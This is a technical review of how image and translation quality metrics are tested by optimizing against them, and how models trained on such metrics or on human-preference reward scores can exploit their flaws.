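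Wang and Simoncelli used the method to compare the mean squared error (MSE) with SSIM. They added noise to 10 photographs at 10 levels, with an MSE from 1 to 512, and generated two pairs of images from each noisy image. One pair had equal MSE and the best and worst SSIM that the search could find. The other had equal SSIM and the best and worst MSE that it could find. Five people, including one of the authors, judged each of the 200 pairs twice. At low noise, they could only guess. At medium and high noise, they distinguished the images in the equal-MSE pairs much more reliably than those in the equal-SSIM pairs, so SSIM was the better model.

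SSIM won the comparison but did not pass the test. At high noise, observers disagreed strongly about which image in an equal-SSIM pair was better. When half the observers firmly prefer one image and half prefer the other, the average is 50%, the same as if nobody could see a difference. Equal-SSIM images with a lot of noise had very noticeable artifacts.

If observers see a difference between the two images, it counts against the fixed model even if the search ended at a local optimum, because the model still gives both images the same score. If they see no difference, a better search might have found a pair with a visible one. Ding and colleagues add that the synthetic images can be so unnatural that a failure has little practical importance. *Group MAD Competition* (Ma et al.) avoids this problem by comparing 16 quality models on the most revealing pairs from 94,880 existing distorted images,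 but it can find only failures already present in that collection.

#### Eigen-distortions

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, test a single model close to a single image. If the model maps an image $x$ to responses $f(x)$ with equal, independent noise on each response, its local sensitivity is given by the Fisher information matrix

$$J = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

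People should notice a change most easily along the eigenvector of $J$ with the largest eigenvalue, and least easily along the one with the smallest. The detection threshold is the smallest strength at which people can reliably see a change, and for a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ it is predicted to be proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The predicted thresholds for eigenvalues of 400 and 4 therefore differ by a factor of 10.

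The metric that compares only the average brightness of two pixels has a matrix with eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0. It predicts that brightening both pixels equally is the most noticeable change, and that brightening one while darkening the other by the same amount is invisible. People would easily see the second change, so the test would expose the fault.

In the experiment, observers saw a photograph and a changed copy for one second each and said which looked more distorted. The researchers varied the strength of the change over 120 trials and defined the threshold as the strength at which the observer was right 75% of the time. A good model's "least noticeable" change should have a far higher threshold than its "most noticeable" one.

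Berardino and colleagues trained several models on human quality ratings from TID2008. On held-out ratings, a generic neural network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86, a weighted version of the VGG network had 0.84, and a 12-parameter model of early vision had 0.82. In the eigen-distortion test, however, the 12-parameter model did substantially better than either network. A simpler version of that model, with a correlation of only 0.74, also beat both. The test used 19 observers but only six photographs, which is a small sample.

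The test covers only small changes around one image, and only the two extreme directions among hundreds of thousands. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that the test can't distinguish two models whose extreme directions are similar, even if the models differ everywhere in between.

#### Model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) look for very different inputs that produce the same responses inside a network. They record a network's responses to a natural image at one stage, then start from white noise and change the pixels until the responses at that stage match. The responses at all later stages then match too, so the network assigns the new image to the same class. To avoid mistaking a failed search for a finding, they accept a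 result only if the responses match far more closely than those of random pairs of training examples and the class is the same.

People assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They weren't asked whether the metamer looked identical to the original, because a network can recognise objects correctly while ignoring many visible details. In ten standard vision networks, metamers from early stages were easy to recognise, but recognition fell to near chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Speech recognition networks failed in a similar way. Adversarial training, which adds images altered to mislead the network to its training data, made the metamers easier to recognise but didn't fix the problem. Among adversarially trained vision networks, those that were more robust to such attacks didn't have significantly more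 recognisable metamers.

A metric that compared images only at a late stage of such a network would give one of these noise-like images a nearly perfect score, so the image would be a bad tie. LPIPS and DISTS combine several stages, and DISTS includes the raw pixels, so a late-stage metamer wouldn't necessarily score well on them. A tester would have to match the images at every stage the metric uses.

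How well people recognised a network's metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks classified them. Testers could therefore use a group of other networks to screen for suspicious images before paying people to look, though this would miss images that fool the whole group. Passing the test is, by itself, weak evidence that a model provides a good quality metric. A model that copied its input would pass, since its only metamer of an image is the image itself, but the corresponding metric would be the mean squared error, which agrees poorly with human judgements of quality.

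## Whether a metric that passes also trains good image models

A photo restoration network works from a damaged input, so it usually can't reproduce the reference the way a search over pixels can. Its results therefore depend mostly on how the metric ranks imperfect images, which the recovery test hardly measures.

Ding and colleagues ran a second experiment to compare metrics as training objectives. They added the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the absolute differences between corresponding pixels, to the ten metrics left after their screening. They then trained 44 networks, one for each combination of the 11 metrics and four tasks. The tasks were removing heavy noise, removing motion blur of an unknown kind, enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction (super-resolution), and compressing it to at most a quarter of a bit per pixel.

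Within each task, all 11 networks had the same design. Each trained first on MAE and then on its own metric. This made training more reliable for metrics that are sensitive to the starting point, such as GMSD. It probably also made those metrics look better than they are, since a network that already produces decent images is less likely to settle on a very poor solution.

### Checking each network on its own metric

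A bad picture from one of these networks could mean that the metric rewards bad pictures or that the training went wrong. To tell which, Ding and colleagues used every metric to score the outputs of all 11 networks for a task, on images outside the training set. If the training worked, the network trained on a given metric should get the best average score on that metric.

Suppose lower scores are better, and the network trained on metric A scores 0.30 on A while the network trained on MAE scores 0.25 on A. A better score on A was achievable, so the training on A failed and the first network's pictures are poor evidence about the metric. If the first network instead scores 0.20 and its pictures still look worse than the second network's, the problem is the metric.

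Of the 44 networks, 43 passed. The exception was the deblurring network trained on MAE, which ranked second on MAE. Its images looked much like those of the network trained on NLPD, the metric that imitates early vision.

This check only compares networks with each other. All the networks for a task started from MAE training, so one that had moved only a little way towards its metric's optimum could still come first. Training from several starting points gives some idea of whether better solutions remain to be found. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HoOPOE*, did this for holograms with CVVDP, a metric that models which differences people can see. Different starts led to different solutions with similarly low losses, so they attribute the bad images to the metric rather than to the optimization. In their example, CVVDP rates an image trained on it more than one unit above an image trained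 on their own loss. One unit should mean that 75% of viewers prefer the higher-scoring image, but they judge the lower-scoring one to look better. They did not test this judgement in their main viewer study, which left out images trained on CVVDP.

Speech research has examples of a metric passing and failing the own-metric check. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) compared noise-removal networks trained with and without a term for PESQ, a standard measure that compares processed speech with a clean recording. For one network, the strongest PESQ term raised the average PESQ score from 2.91 to 3.73 on recordings like the training data, and from 1.85 to 2.32 on a different dataset. PESQ passed the check there, but the results from 12 expert listeners imply that listeners would prefer the version trained without it in about 85% of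 direct comparisons. With a second network, which learned from an imitation of PESQ, the score rose from 3.35 to 3.42 on recordings like the training data but fell from 2.21 to 2.16 on the other dataset. A developer who ran the check only on recordings like the training data would have missed that failure.

### What viewers preferred

Ding and colleagues then asked 25 people to compare the networks' outputs. The 11 networks formed 55 pairs, which were compared on 20 test images for each of four tasks, giving 4,400 pairs of pictures. Viewers saw the two pictures with the reference between them, could zoom in, and chose the better one. At least five people judged each pair, and the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to rank the networks on each task from these choices.

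No metric did best on all four tasks. MAE and MS-SSIM did best in denoising, while LPIPS and DISTS did best in deblurring, super-resolution and compression. DISTS was significantly better than LPIPS only in super-resolution. MS-SSIM was not statistically significantly better than MAE on any task, although it predicts the ratings in existing databases far better. Many of the more elaborate metrics did worse than MAE.

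The recovery test partly predicted these results. MS-SSIM and DISTS had both recovered the reference, and MAE is zero only for an identical copy. But LPIPS, which had left visible artifacts when the search started from noise, trained networks about as well as DISTS in two of the three tasks where they led. NLPD recovered the reference but did not lead on any task. None of the metrics that failed badly at recovery led on any task, so the test seems useful for ruling metrics out, though it doesn't show which of the passing metrics will train the best models.

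Ding and colleagues also compared each metric's ranking of the 11 networks with the viewers' ranking. LPIPS and DISTS had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in every task except denoising. No other metric exceeded 0.60 in any task, and with only 11 networks, a correlation below about 0.62 is not significantly different from zero. The correlations are low partly because a metric almost always ranks the network trained on it first. If viewers ranked that network last but their order for the other ten matched the metric's exactly, the correlation would be only 0.5.

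A metric that fails the recovery test can still compare other networks' outputs well. PieAPP, the learned metric that had made a JPEG-compressed picture worse, agreed with 73% of viewers' votes in deblurring, 74% in super-resolution and 82% in compression. LPIPS agreed with 79%, 77% and 83%. None of the networks had trained on PieAPP, so none had learned to exploit its errors. At least one had trained on GMSD, and GMSD agreed with fewer than half of the votes in every task except compression.

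Limiting what the optimiser can change offers similar protection. Chen and colleagues found CVVDP unsuitable for adjusting the millions of pixels in a hologram, but used it successfully to choose 12 weights for a simpler loss, over 1,300 trials. Viewers preferred holograms trained on the resulting loss to those from the next best alternative 68% of the time. With so few numbers to adjust, the search was much less likely to produce the strange images that CVVDP overrates.

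### Why a metric that passes can still produce blur

Optimizing either MS-SSIM or NLPD recovered a known image from noise, but networks trained on these metrics often blurred fine detail. The blur comes from uncertainty about the original image, which is absent from the recovery test because the metric is given the original.

Suppose thin lines of brightness 200 cover a quarter of a surface of brightness 0. The network's input is so blurred that every pixel seems equally likely to be on a line. If the network leaves the surface blank, its mean absolute error is a quarter of 200, or 50. If it draws lines of the right density in random places, a pixel is wrong when exactly one of the two images has a line there. The probability of this is 2 × ¼ × ¾, or ⅜, so the error is 75. The blank surface scores better, even though only the redrawn one looks right. Under squared error, the best choice is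 a uniform grey of 50, the average of all the possibilities.

In both cases the original lines would score a perfect zero, so no bad image ties with or beats them. But the network can't reach that optimum, and among the images it can reach, a smooth one scores best. Ding and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the blur produced by MAE, MS-SSIM and NLPD. DISTS has a term for overall texture, so it can give the redrawn lines a good score. Tolerance for redrawn texture causes problems in denoising, where networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS sometimes left noise in smooth areas because it resembled plausible texture.

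Codecs that blur images need more bits to reach a given perceived quality. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) reports that the codecs with the best PSNR (a rescaled squared error) needed two to three times the bitrate to reach the same quality as judged by viewers. The codecs differ in more than their objectives, so the metric may not explain the whole difference. Still, although squared error passes the recovery test more easily than any other metric, optimising it does not guarantee an efficient codec.

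### Artifacts as traces of what a metric ignores

Networks trained with different metrics produced images with different faults, and Ding and colleagues used those faults to work out what each metric did not constrain.

| Metric | Recovery test | Typical fault after training |
|---|---|---|
| MS-SSIM, NLPD | Recovered the reference | Blur, some wrong colours |
| DISTS | Recovered the reference | Leftover noise in smooth areas |
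| LPIPS | Recovered most structure, with artifacts | Leftover noise in smooth areas |
| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | Did not recover it | Ringing |
| MAD | Did not recover it | White dots |
| CW-SSIM | Did not recover it | Blur, repeating patterns |
| VIF | Did not recover it | Too much contrast |

Ringing is a set of ripples beside an edge. FSIM, VSI and GMSD permit it because they rely heavily on the strength of local brightness changes and give too little weight to other properties, such as brightness itself. For example, a simplified one-dimensional metric that compares only the sizes of the steps between neighbouring pixels would treat a ripple of 10, 20, 10, 20 as identical to a smooth ramp of 10, 20, 30, 40, since every step is 10 in both. A network that can't reconstruct the ramp can therefore draw the ripple without getting a worse score. GMSD also produced rather dark pictures in denoising,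 which fits its insensitivity to uniform changes of brightness.

The white dots came from MAD (most apparent distortion, a metric unrelated to the MAD competition described earlier). For strong distortions, MAD compares statistics of filter responses, and many different pictures share the same statistics. For example, a patch of 100 pixels in which every pixel is 2 grey levels above or below the average has a standard deviation of 2. A flat patch with a single pixel about 20 levels brighter than the rest can have the same average and standard deviation. MAD uses more statistics than these two, but Ding and colleagues believe it still uses too few to describe natural images.

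These diagnoses are plausible, but Ding and colleagues inferred them from the pictures and did not repair the metrics and train again. A study of 3D scenes comes closer to a proper test. 3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as millions of soft, translucent blobs called splats, which software can render from any viewpoint. Özyılkan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Drop-In Perceptual Optimization for 3D Gaussian Splatting*, adjusted the splats with a metric called Wasserstein distortion. It compares the local mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\nu$ of each VGG feature in the original with the values $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ in the rendered picture:

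$$d = \sqrt{(\mu-\hat\mu)^2 + (\nu-\hat\nu)^2}.$$

Training with the metric produced sharp textures, but it also produced web-like patterns where there were too few splats for the detail. A few long, thin splats could match the mean and spread of a dense texture without resembling it. Adding a small amount of the usual loss, which combines MAE and SSIM, suppressed the webs without adding splats. In the main comparison, viewers chose results from this mixture about 2.3 times as often as results from the usual loss alone. The fix supports this explanation of the webs, because the added loss penalises differences that the mean and spread miss.

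But allowing more splats also reduced the webs, and Özyılkan and colleagues note that the same metric works well by itself for compressing flat images. Testing a metric on freely adjustable pixels would therefore probably miss this artifact. The test has to include the system the metric will train, with its real limits.

### Super-resolution with random weights

*The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six metrics that should all have a unique optimum. Each was built like DISTS, with raw pixels among its features, but used a different network to extract the rest. Five of the networks had been trained on images. The sixth was VGG-16 with random weights, and its metric also weighted the features randomly. Zhang and colleagues used each metric to train the same super-resolution model, after a first stage of training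 with MAE as the loss.

The table gives each metric's average rank correlation with human ratings on four databases, and the quality of the pictures it produced, on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Network inside the metric | Correlation with human ratings | Quality, metric alone | Quality, with adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 61.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 62.12 |
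| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 61.64 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.750 | 57.85 | 61.87 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.04 | 61.99 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 57.99 | 55.71 |

For comparison, the original pictures scored 64.36 and training on MAE alone gave 51.98. When the metric was the only objective in the second stage, the most accurate metric gave the best pictures, but the least accurate came second. Across all six metrics, the rank correlation between accuracy and picture quality is only 0.2. The result for random weights is plausible because random filters still respond to edges and textures, and the raw pixels constrain the overall picture. The spread in scores from 42 to 59 also shows that a unique optimum does little to guarantee good pictures.

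The study's weakness is that no person judged the pictures. The quality figures are averages from four no-reference metrics. Zhang and colleagues sensibly avoided full-reference metrics, which would favour networks trained on similar ones, but no-reference metrics are also proxies. Both VGG-16 metrics produced visible checkerboard or zipper patterns, yet one of the four, DeQA-Score, gave their pictures about 64.0, compared with 65.0 for the originals. Another, LIQE, scored CLIP-ViT slightly above the trained VGG-16, while the other three scored it far below. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) argues that metrics should support human judgement of restored images and not become the goal, and these disagreements illustrate why.

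Pictures from random VGG-16 scored higher than those from ResNet-50 on all four metrics, so that comparison doesn't depend on a single odd score. The very low figure for CLIP-ViT is harder to interpret. Scoring its pictures with CLIP-ViT itself would help show whether it gives high scores to bad pictures or is merely hard to train on. Adding a lightly weighted MAE term raised CLIP-ViT's average to 52.86 but slightly lowered the average for trained VGG-16, so a pixel term seems to help most when the metric leaves much of the image unconstrained.

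Zhang and colleagues also added an adversarial loss, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones while the first network learns to fool it. A fixed metric misses the same artifacts throughout training, but the discriminator keeps learning and can start using a recurring artifact to identify generated pictures. With this loss, the checkerboard patterns largely disappeared and the five metrics with trained networks scored within half a point of one another. Random VGG-16's score worsened from 57.99 to 55.71.

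Zhang and colleagues conclude that the adversarial loss dominates once the metric is reasonably accurate. The figures fit that conclusion, though a no-reference metric doesn't measure whether the added texture was in the original. A discriminator also can't replace a quality metric. When Ding and colleagues used the output of an adversarial loss to rate individual images, its rank correlation with human ratings on the LIVE database was only 0.366.

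## Testing image scores that use no reference

When a search maximises a no-reference score $q(x)$, the tester has no reference score to check the result against. If the search stops at a bad picture that scores 4.2 out of 5, the tester can't tell whether the search stalled or found the metric's optimum. Knowing that the scale ends at 5 doesn't help, because nobody knows which version of a particular photograph should score 5.

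The tester can still compare the result with the starting image $x_0$. If the search ends at an image $x^*$ with $q(x^*) > q(x_0)$ and people prefer $x_0$, the metric has ranked the pair wrongly, even if the search stopped early or $x_0$ is itself a poor image.

### Maximising the score directly

The simplest search changes the pixels to make the score as high as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x q(x).$$

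*When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents* shows what happens with LIQE, one of the more accurate no-reference metrics. LIQE is built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It compares crops of the image with descriptions of five quality levels, from "bad" (1) to "perfect" (5), converts the similarities into probabilities $p(v\,|\,x)$, and averages the levels:

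$$q(x) = \sum_{v=1}^{5} v\;p(v\,|\,x).$$

Probabilities of 0.1 for "fair", 0.6 for "good" and 0.3 for "perfect" give a score of 4.2. Any change that moves the crops' features towards the text for "perfect" raises the score, whether or not the picture looks better. When the researchers maximised LIQE starting from a distorted photograph, the score rose, but the search added pronounced distortions of texture and colour and left the picture worse than before.

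Older and simpler metrics fail in the same way. In *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) maximised the scores of four other metrics. BRISQUE uses hand-designed statistics of natural photographs, CORNIA uses a learned codebook of image patches, and Ma19 and UNIQUE are neural networks. All four searches raised predicted quality but produced annoying distortions.

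### Staying close to the starting image

An obvious remedy is to penalise distance from the starting image:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; D_0(x, x_0) - \lambda\,q(x).$$

Here $D_0$ is a full-reference distance, called the fidelity term, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the quality score relative to it. This is a form of maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which looks for the most probable clean image given a damaged one. The fidelity term measures how well $x$ accounts for $x_0$, and the quality score stands in for the probability that $x$ is a natural picture. This substitution is the weak point because most metrics were trained to rank photographs with a limited range of damage, and nothing in that training ensures that a strange image gets a low score.

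With LIQE, no value of $\lambda$ produced a better picture than the starting one. At low values, the search raised the score through changes too small to see. As $\lambda$ increased, artifacts became visible, until the result was the same as maximising LIQE alone.

Invisible changes can raise a score a lot because an image has so many pixels. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. If changing each number by one grey level in the right direction adds two millionths of a point, changing them all adds about 1.6 points. A fidelity term that allows a change of one grey level can't prevent this.

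### Searching through a diffusion model

The researchers then kept the same objective but stopped adjusting pixels. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A method called EDICT makes these steps reversible by running two coupled copies of the process, so the search can begin from the noise that reproduces $x_0$ and adjust that noise instead. If $h$ is the process that turns noise $z$ into an image, the search looks for

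$$z^* = \arg\min_z\; D_0\big(h(z), x_0\big) - \lambda\,q\big(h(z)\big).$$

A small change in $z$ tends to alter the picture in ways the diffusion model learned from real images, such as sharper fur or a cleaner edge. It is much harder to find a $z$ that produces a pattern of unrelated one-level pixel changes.

The fidelity term shrinks both images by a factor of 32 in each direction before comparing them, so a 512-pixel photograph becomes a 16-by-16 thumbnail. It therefore constrains the layout and broad colours but not the detail. An add-on called ControlNet also conditions the diffusion model on the starting image. Removing the fidelity term let the overall colours drift, and removing ControlNet gave over-smoothed, cartoon-like pictures with invented content. With both in place, the search with LIQE removed blur from an animal's tail and restored natural-looking fur.

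### Which of eight metrics gave the best pictures

The researchers also used this search to compare eight metrics. With each metric, they enhanced 500 photographs that had realistic mixtures of damage. For each of the 28 pairs of metrics, they chose 20 photographs on which the two results differed strongly, and 25 people picked the better result for each photograph. In the table, a difference of one unit in the viewers' score means that viewers choose the higher-scoring metric's result 75% of the time. The correlations with human ratings come from SPAQ, a database of smartphone photographs that none of the metrics had been trained on.

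| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Viewers' score for its pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LIQE | 0.881 | 1.220 |
| MUSIQ | 0.853 | 1.088 |
| UNIQUE | 0.838 | 0.870 |
| HyperIQA | 0.776 | 0.433 |
| DBCNN | 0.789 | 0.294 |
| CLIPIQA+ | 0.855 | −0.812 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.827 | −0.886 |
| NIQE | 0.706 | −2.218 |

The most accurate metric produced the best pictures and the least accurate produced the worst, but the two rankings differed considerably in between. CLIPIQA+ ranked second in accuracy but sixth in picture quality. Its picture-quality score implies that viewers would choose LIQE's picture over its own about 91% of the time, although both metrics are built on CLIP. The researchers suggest that CLIPIQA+ learned too little about quality because its makers kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained only the text prompts. The rank correlation between accuracy and picture quality is about 0.62,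 which isn't significantly different from zero with only eight metrics.

Searches with CLIPIQA+ barely changed the pictures. This was an advantage over NIQE on photographs that were already good, because NIQE added distortions to them, but it also meant that bad photographs did not improve. A tester who looked only for new artifacts would have passed CLIPIQA+ despite this weakness.

The viewers in this comparison never saw the starting photographs, so the scores don't show whether any metric improved them. In a later experiment, the researchers built a new metric, MS-LIQE, which adds MUSIQ's use of several image scales to LIQE, and used it to refine the output of existing enhancement software. Viewers preferred the refined version to the original output in 77% to 88% of trials, depending on the task. The experiment used only ten pictures per task, again selected for large differences, so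 the typical benefit is probably smaller. Still, it is good evidence that a no-reference score can improve pictures when the search is restricted enough.

### A restricted search can hide the fault

LIQE itself did not change between the experiment in which it ruined a photograph and the one in which it came first. If $h$ is fully reversible, every image corresponds to some noise, and therefore

$$\max_z q\big(h(z)\big) = \max_x q(x).$$

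The bad image still maximises LIQE, but the search doesn't reach it because it runs for at most 40 steps and the fidelity term constrains it. The diffusion model also works on a compressed version of the image, which can't represent every pixel pattern, so the search can't reach some bad images at all. Those images would still get high scores if another optimiser produced them.

Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (2025) applied another optimiser to MUSIQ, which came second in the latent search. In *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, they fine-tuned an image-enlarging network directly to raise its MUSIQ score, and structured artifacts appeared in the output. They removed the artifacts with LoRA, which limits training to small low-rank changes to the network's weights. As with the diffusion model, the fix restricted the optimiser and left the metric unchanged.

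A clean result from a restricted search is enough for a developer who will always use the metric with the same restriction, but it is a poor basis for calling the metric safe. The latent search paper states that its rankings apply only within its framework. A tester should therefore also run an unrestricted pixel search, and record the diffusion model, fidelity term and number of steps with any clean result.

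### Measuring robustness to small changes

Zhang, Li and colleagues looked for changes to an image that people couldn't see but that moved its score as far as possible, up or down. They used the same four metrics, four ways of measuring distance and 12 starting images. For each combination, they generated 32 altered images, asked 15 people which ones looked different from the starting image, and kept the invisible change that moved the score most.

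The 12 originals and their altered copies then formed a test set of 24 images for each metric and distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that the metrics' rank correlations with human ratings fell from about 0.90 or higher to between −0.18 and 0.24. Twelve images is a small sample, but the drop was large for every metric and every distance. UNIQUE was the least stable of the four. The researchers argued that a metric must pass this test before it can guide MAP enhancement. But UNIQUE placed third in the later latent search, which suggests that a metric can fail the test and still be useful if the search avoids changes like those in the altered copies.

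Changes that caused errors in one metric mostly didn't cause them in another. In 43 of 48 such tests, the correlation stayed above 0.8, and the lowest was 0.61. A second metric can therefore help detect this kind of error, provided nobody has optimised against it too. It's less reliable against a deliberate attacker, since *SEGA* (2025) presents an attack designed to transfer to metrics whose inner workings the attacker can't inspect.

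In a larger 2024 benchmark, *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues tried nine attacks on 15 metrics and found all 15 vulnerable. They scaled the scores so that unaltered images fell between 0 and 1. On that scale, the average gain from an attack ranged from 0.104 for MANIQA to 2.591 for FPR. FPR, the easiest metric to manipulate, tries to make up for the missing reference by predicting the features of the undamaged image, so a predicted reference can't replace a real one.

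The averages are a poor guide for choosing a training objective because they mix two kinds of attack. Some add one fixed pattern to every image, while others follow the gradient separately for each image, as in the bounded search from a reference. Training resembles the gradient attacks more closely, so those results matter more here. On one standard gradient attack, I-FGSM, MANIQA's score distribution shifted by 1.403, measured by energy distance. That was the fourth-largest shift among the 15 metrics, although MANIQA ranked first on average gain. CLIP-IQA had the smallest shift, at 0.836.

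Robustness to small changes is also weak evidence that a metric will catch visible faults. Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues picked MUSIQ partly because it agreed with people on 82.7% of test pairs of enlarged pictures, the highest rate among seven shortlisted metrics. They also tested it on 1,270 sets of pictures, each containing an original and four enhanced versions, at least one of which people had judged worse than the original. In 95% of the sets, MUSIQ ranked a worse version above one that people had judged about equal to the original. Ranking five pictures at random would produce such an error at most 90% of the time, so MUSIQ did worse than chance. The researchers suggest that some of the faults may be impossible to recognise without the original for comparison.

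### Image generators trained on human-preference scores

An image generated from text has no original to compare it with, since a prompt such as "a photo of a cow" fits countless pictures. Developers therefore score these images with reward models, as they do for language. One of the best known is HPS (Human Preference Score), a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between generated images.

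*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train the image generator Janus-Pro on HPS and on two scores for how well an image matches its prompt. One came from the object detector Grounding DINO, and the other from ORM, a language model that can read images. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but lowered the prompt-matching scores and made the pictures over-saturated. Training on either prompt-matching score did the reverse, giving plainer pictures with lower aesthetic scores. All the rewards led to structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the object detector helped only partly.

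To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of generated images and scored each pair with existing models. In each pair, people had marked one image as free of artifacts and the other as flawed.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
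| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS did little better than chance. Whenever it was wrong, it scored the flawed image higher than the clean one, so training on it can favour the flaw. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave ties, and a tie doesn't train the generator to avoid artifacts. MANIQA, which had the smallest average gain in the 2024 benchmark, gave the flawed image the higher score in 60% of pairs.

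Hong and colleagues also used a more independent measure, a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, judges the pictures. For the larger Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters, training on HPS raised the aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475. For the version with 1 billion parameters, realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452. The smaller model started from much less realistic pictures, so HPS could perhaps improve it more before the score's errors began to matter. A picture with artifacts doesn't prove that training made the generator worse overall, so the tester needs to compare it with pictures the generator made before HPS training.

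The direction of the damage depends on the score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, also found over-saturation when they trained on HPSv2, but training on UnifiedReward made pictures unnaturally dark while the reward kept rising. They noticed both by looking at the images. They blame part of the problem on GRPO, a training method that generates a group of images for each prompt and converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

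$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

Scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give the same advantages, so a trivial difference in scores affects the generator's training as much as a large one. Their method replaces the scores with win rates from a model that compares images in pairs. They report less reward hacking, and attribute this partly to the wider spread of win rates. But they still apply the same formula, and when four images have a clear order, their win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 give the same four advantages. In that case, any benefit must come from the pairwise model ranking the images better.

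An easy safeguard is to score the results with reward models not used in training. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) trains generators on HPSv2.1 and also reports PickScore, ImageReward and two versions of UnifiedReward. A fall in those scores is a useful warning, as it was for Hong and colleagues, but a rise is less reassuring. Even ImageReward, the best existing score in their test, ranked the flawed image higher in 62 of the 202 pairs.

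*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward while people judge the images to be worse, so the decisive test needs people. Recent human comparisons don't always include the images needed for this test. In *HPSv3++* (2026), 12 people compared images for 100 prompts from two copies of a generator, which were trained the same way but on different scores. They preferred the copy trained on the new score, HPSv3++, to the copy trained on its predecessor, HPSv3, in 77.5% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the new score is a better training objective, but both copies could still be worse than the generator was before training. Including images from the generator before training would have settled that.

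## Testing language metrics that compare with a reference text

Machine translation is the area of language processing closest to the image case, because researchers have long scored translations by comparing them with one that a person wrote. Older metrics such as BLEU count shared words and phrases. Newer ones such as BLEURT and COMET are neural networks that predict human ratings. Because these metrics take a good reference translation as input, a tester can start from a bad text, search for a higher score, and check whether the search produces a good translation. Ding and colleagues ran a similar test with images.

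Let $s$ be the source sentence, $r$ the reference translation, $h$ a candidate, and $m(s,h,r)$ a score where higher is better. The tester picks a bad starting text, such as an unrelated sentence or the reference with half its words missing, and looks for

$$h^* = \arg\max_h\; m(s,h,r).$$

The tester then compares $m(s,h^*,r)$ with the reference's own score, $m(s,r,r)$, and someone reads $h^*$ to check whether it means the same as the reference. If the reference is "The shop closes at nine", then "The store shuts at nine" passes and "The shop closes at five" fails, even though the second sentence shares more words with the reference.

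### Checking the four assumptions of the image test

The image test relies on a reference that everyone accepts as good, a known best score, usable gradients, and a result that someone can judge at a glance. These conditions all hold less well for text.

Human translations are usually good references, but some are poor. In *MetricX-24*, the paper on Google's translation metric of that name, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) replaced the Chinese–English references in a standard test set because those references were known to be poor. A search against a bad reference can succeed and still return a bad translation. A second human translation of the same sentence helps, because the difference between the two scores shows how much the metric varies between good texts.

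The best score is harder to establish, because a learned language metric need not give its top score to a copy of the reference. Juraska and colleagues tried to train MetricX-24 to do so by adding references to the training data as candidates with a perfect rating. Their main version still ranked only 75% of the corresponding test pairs correctly. These pairs seem to compare a copy of the reference with a machine translation, and in some of the pairs counted as errors, the machine translation may have been better. A tester therefore can't treat the reference's score as the maximum and has to allow for candidates that deserve a higher one, as with the image metric VIF.

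An injective mapping doesn't help here either, because good paraphrases should score about as well as the reference.

Gradients cause the most trouble in practice. A pixel can change from 100 to 100.3, but no word lies a third of the way from "nine" to "five". The metric's network turns each word into a vector, and following the gradient with respect to that vector leads to vectors that correspond to no word. A search can instead use the gradient as a hint about which word to swap, choose among complete sentences from a translation model, or train that model to produce higher-scoring ones. The last two methods only reach sentences that the model is reasonably likely to write, so failing to find a spurious optimum may reflect the model's limits more than the metric's quality.

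Anyone judging the result can see that a sentence is unrelated to the reference, but can easily miss a wrong digit in a long sentence. Software can compare numbers and names, but a person still has to check the rest.

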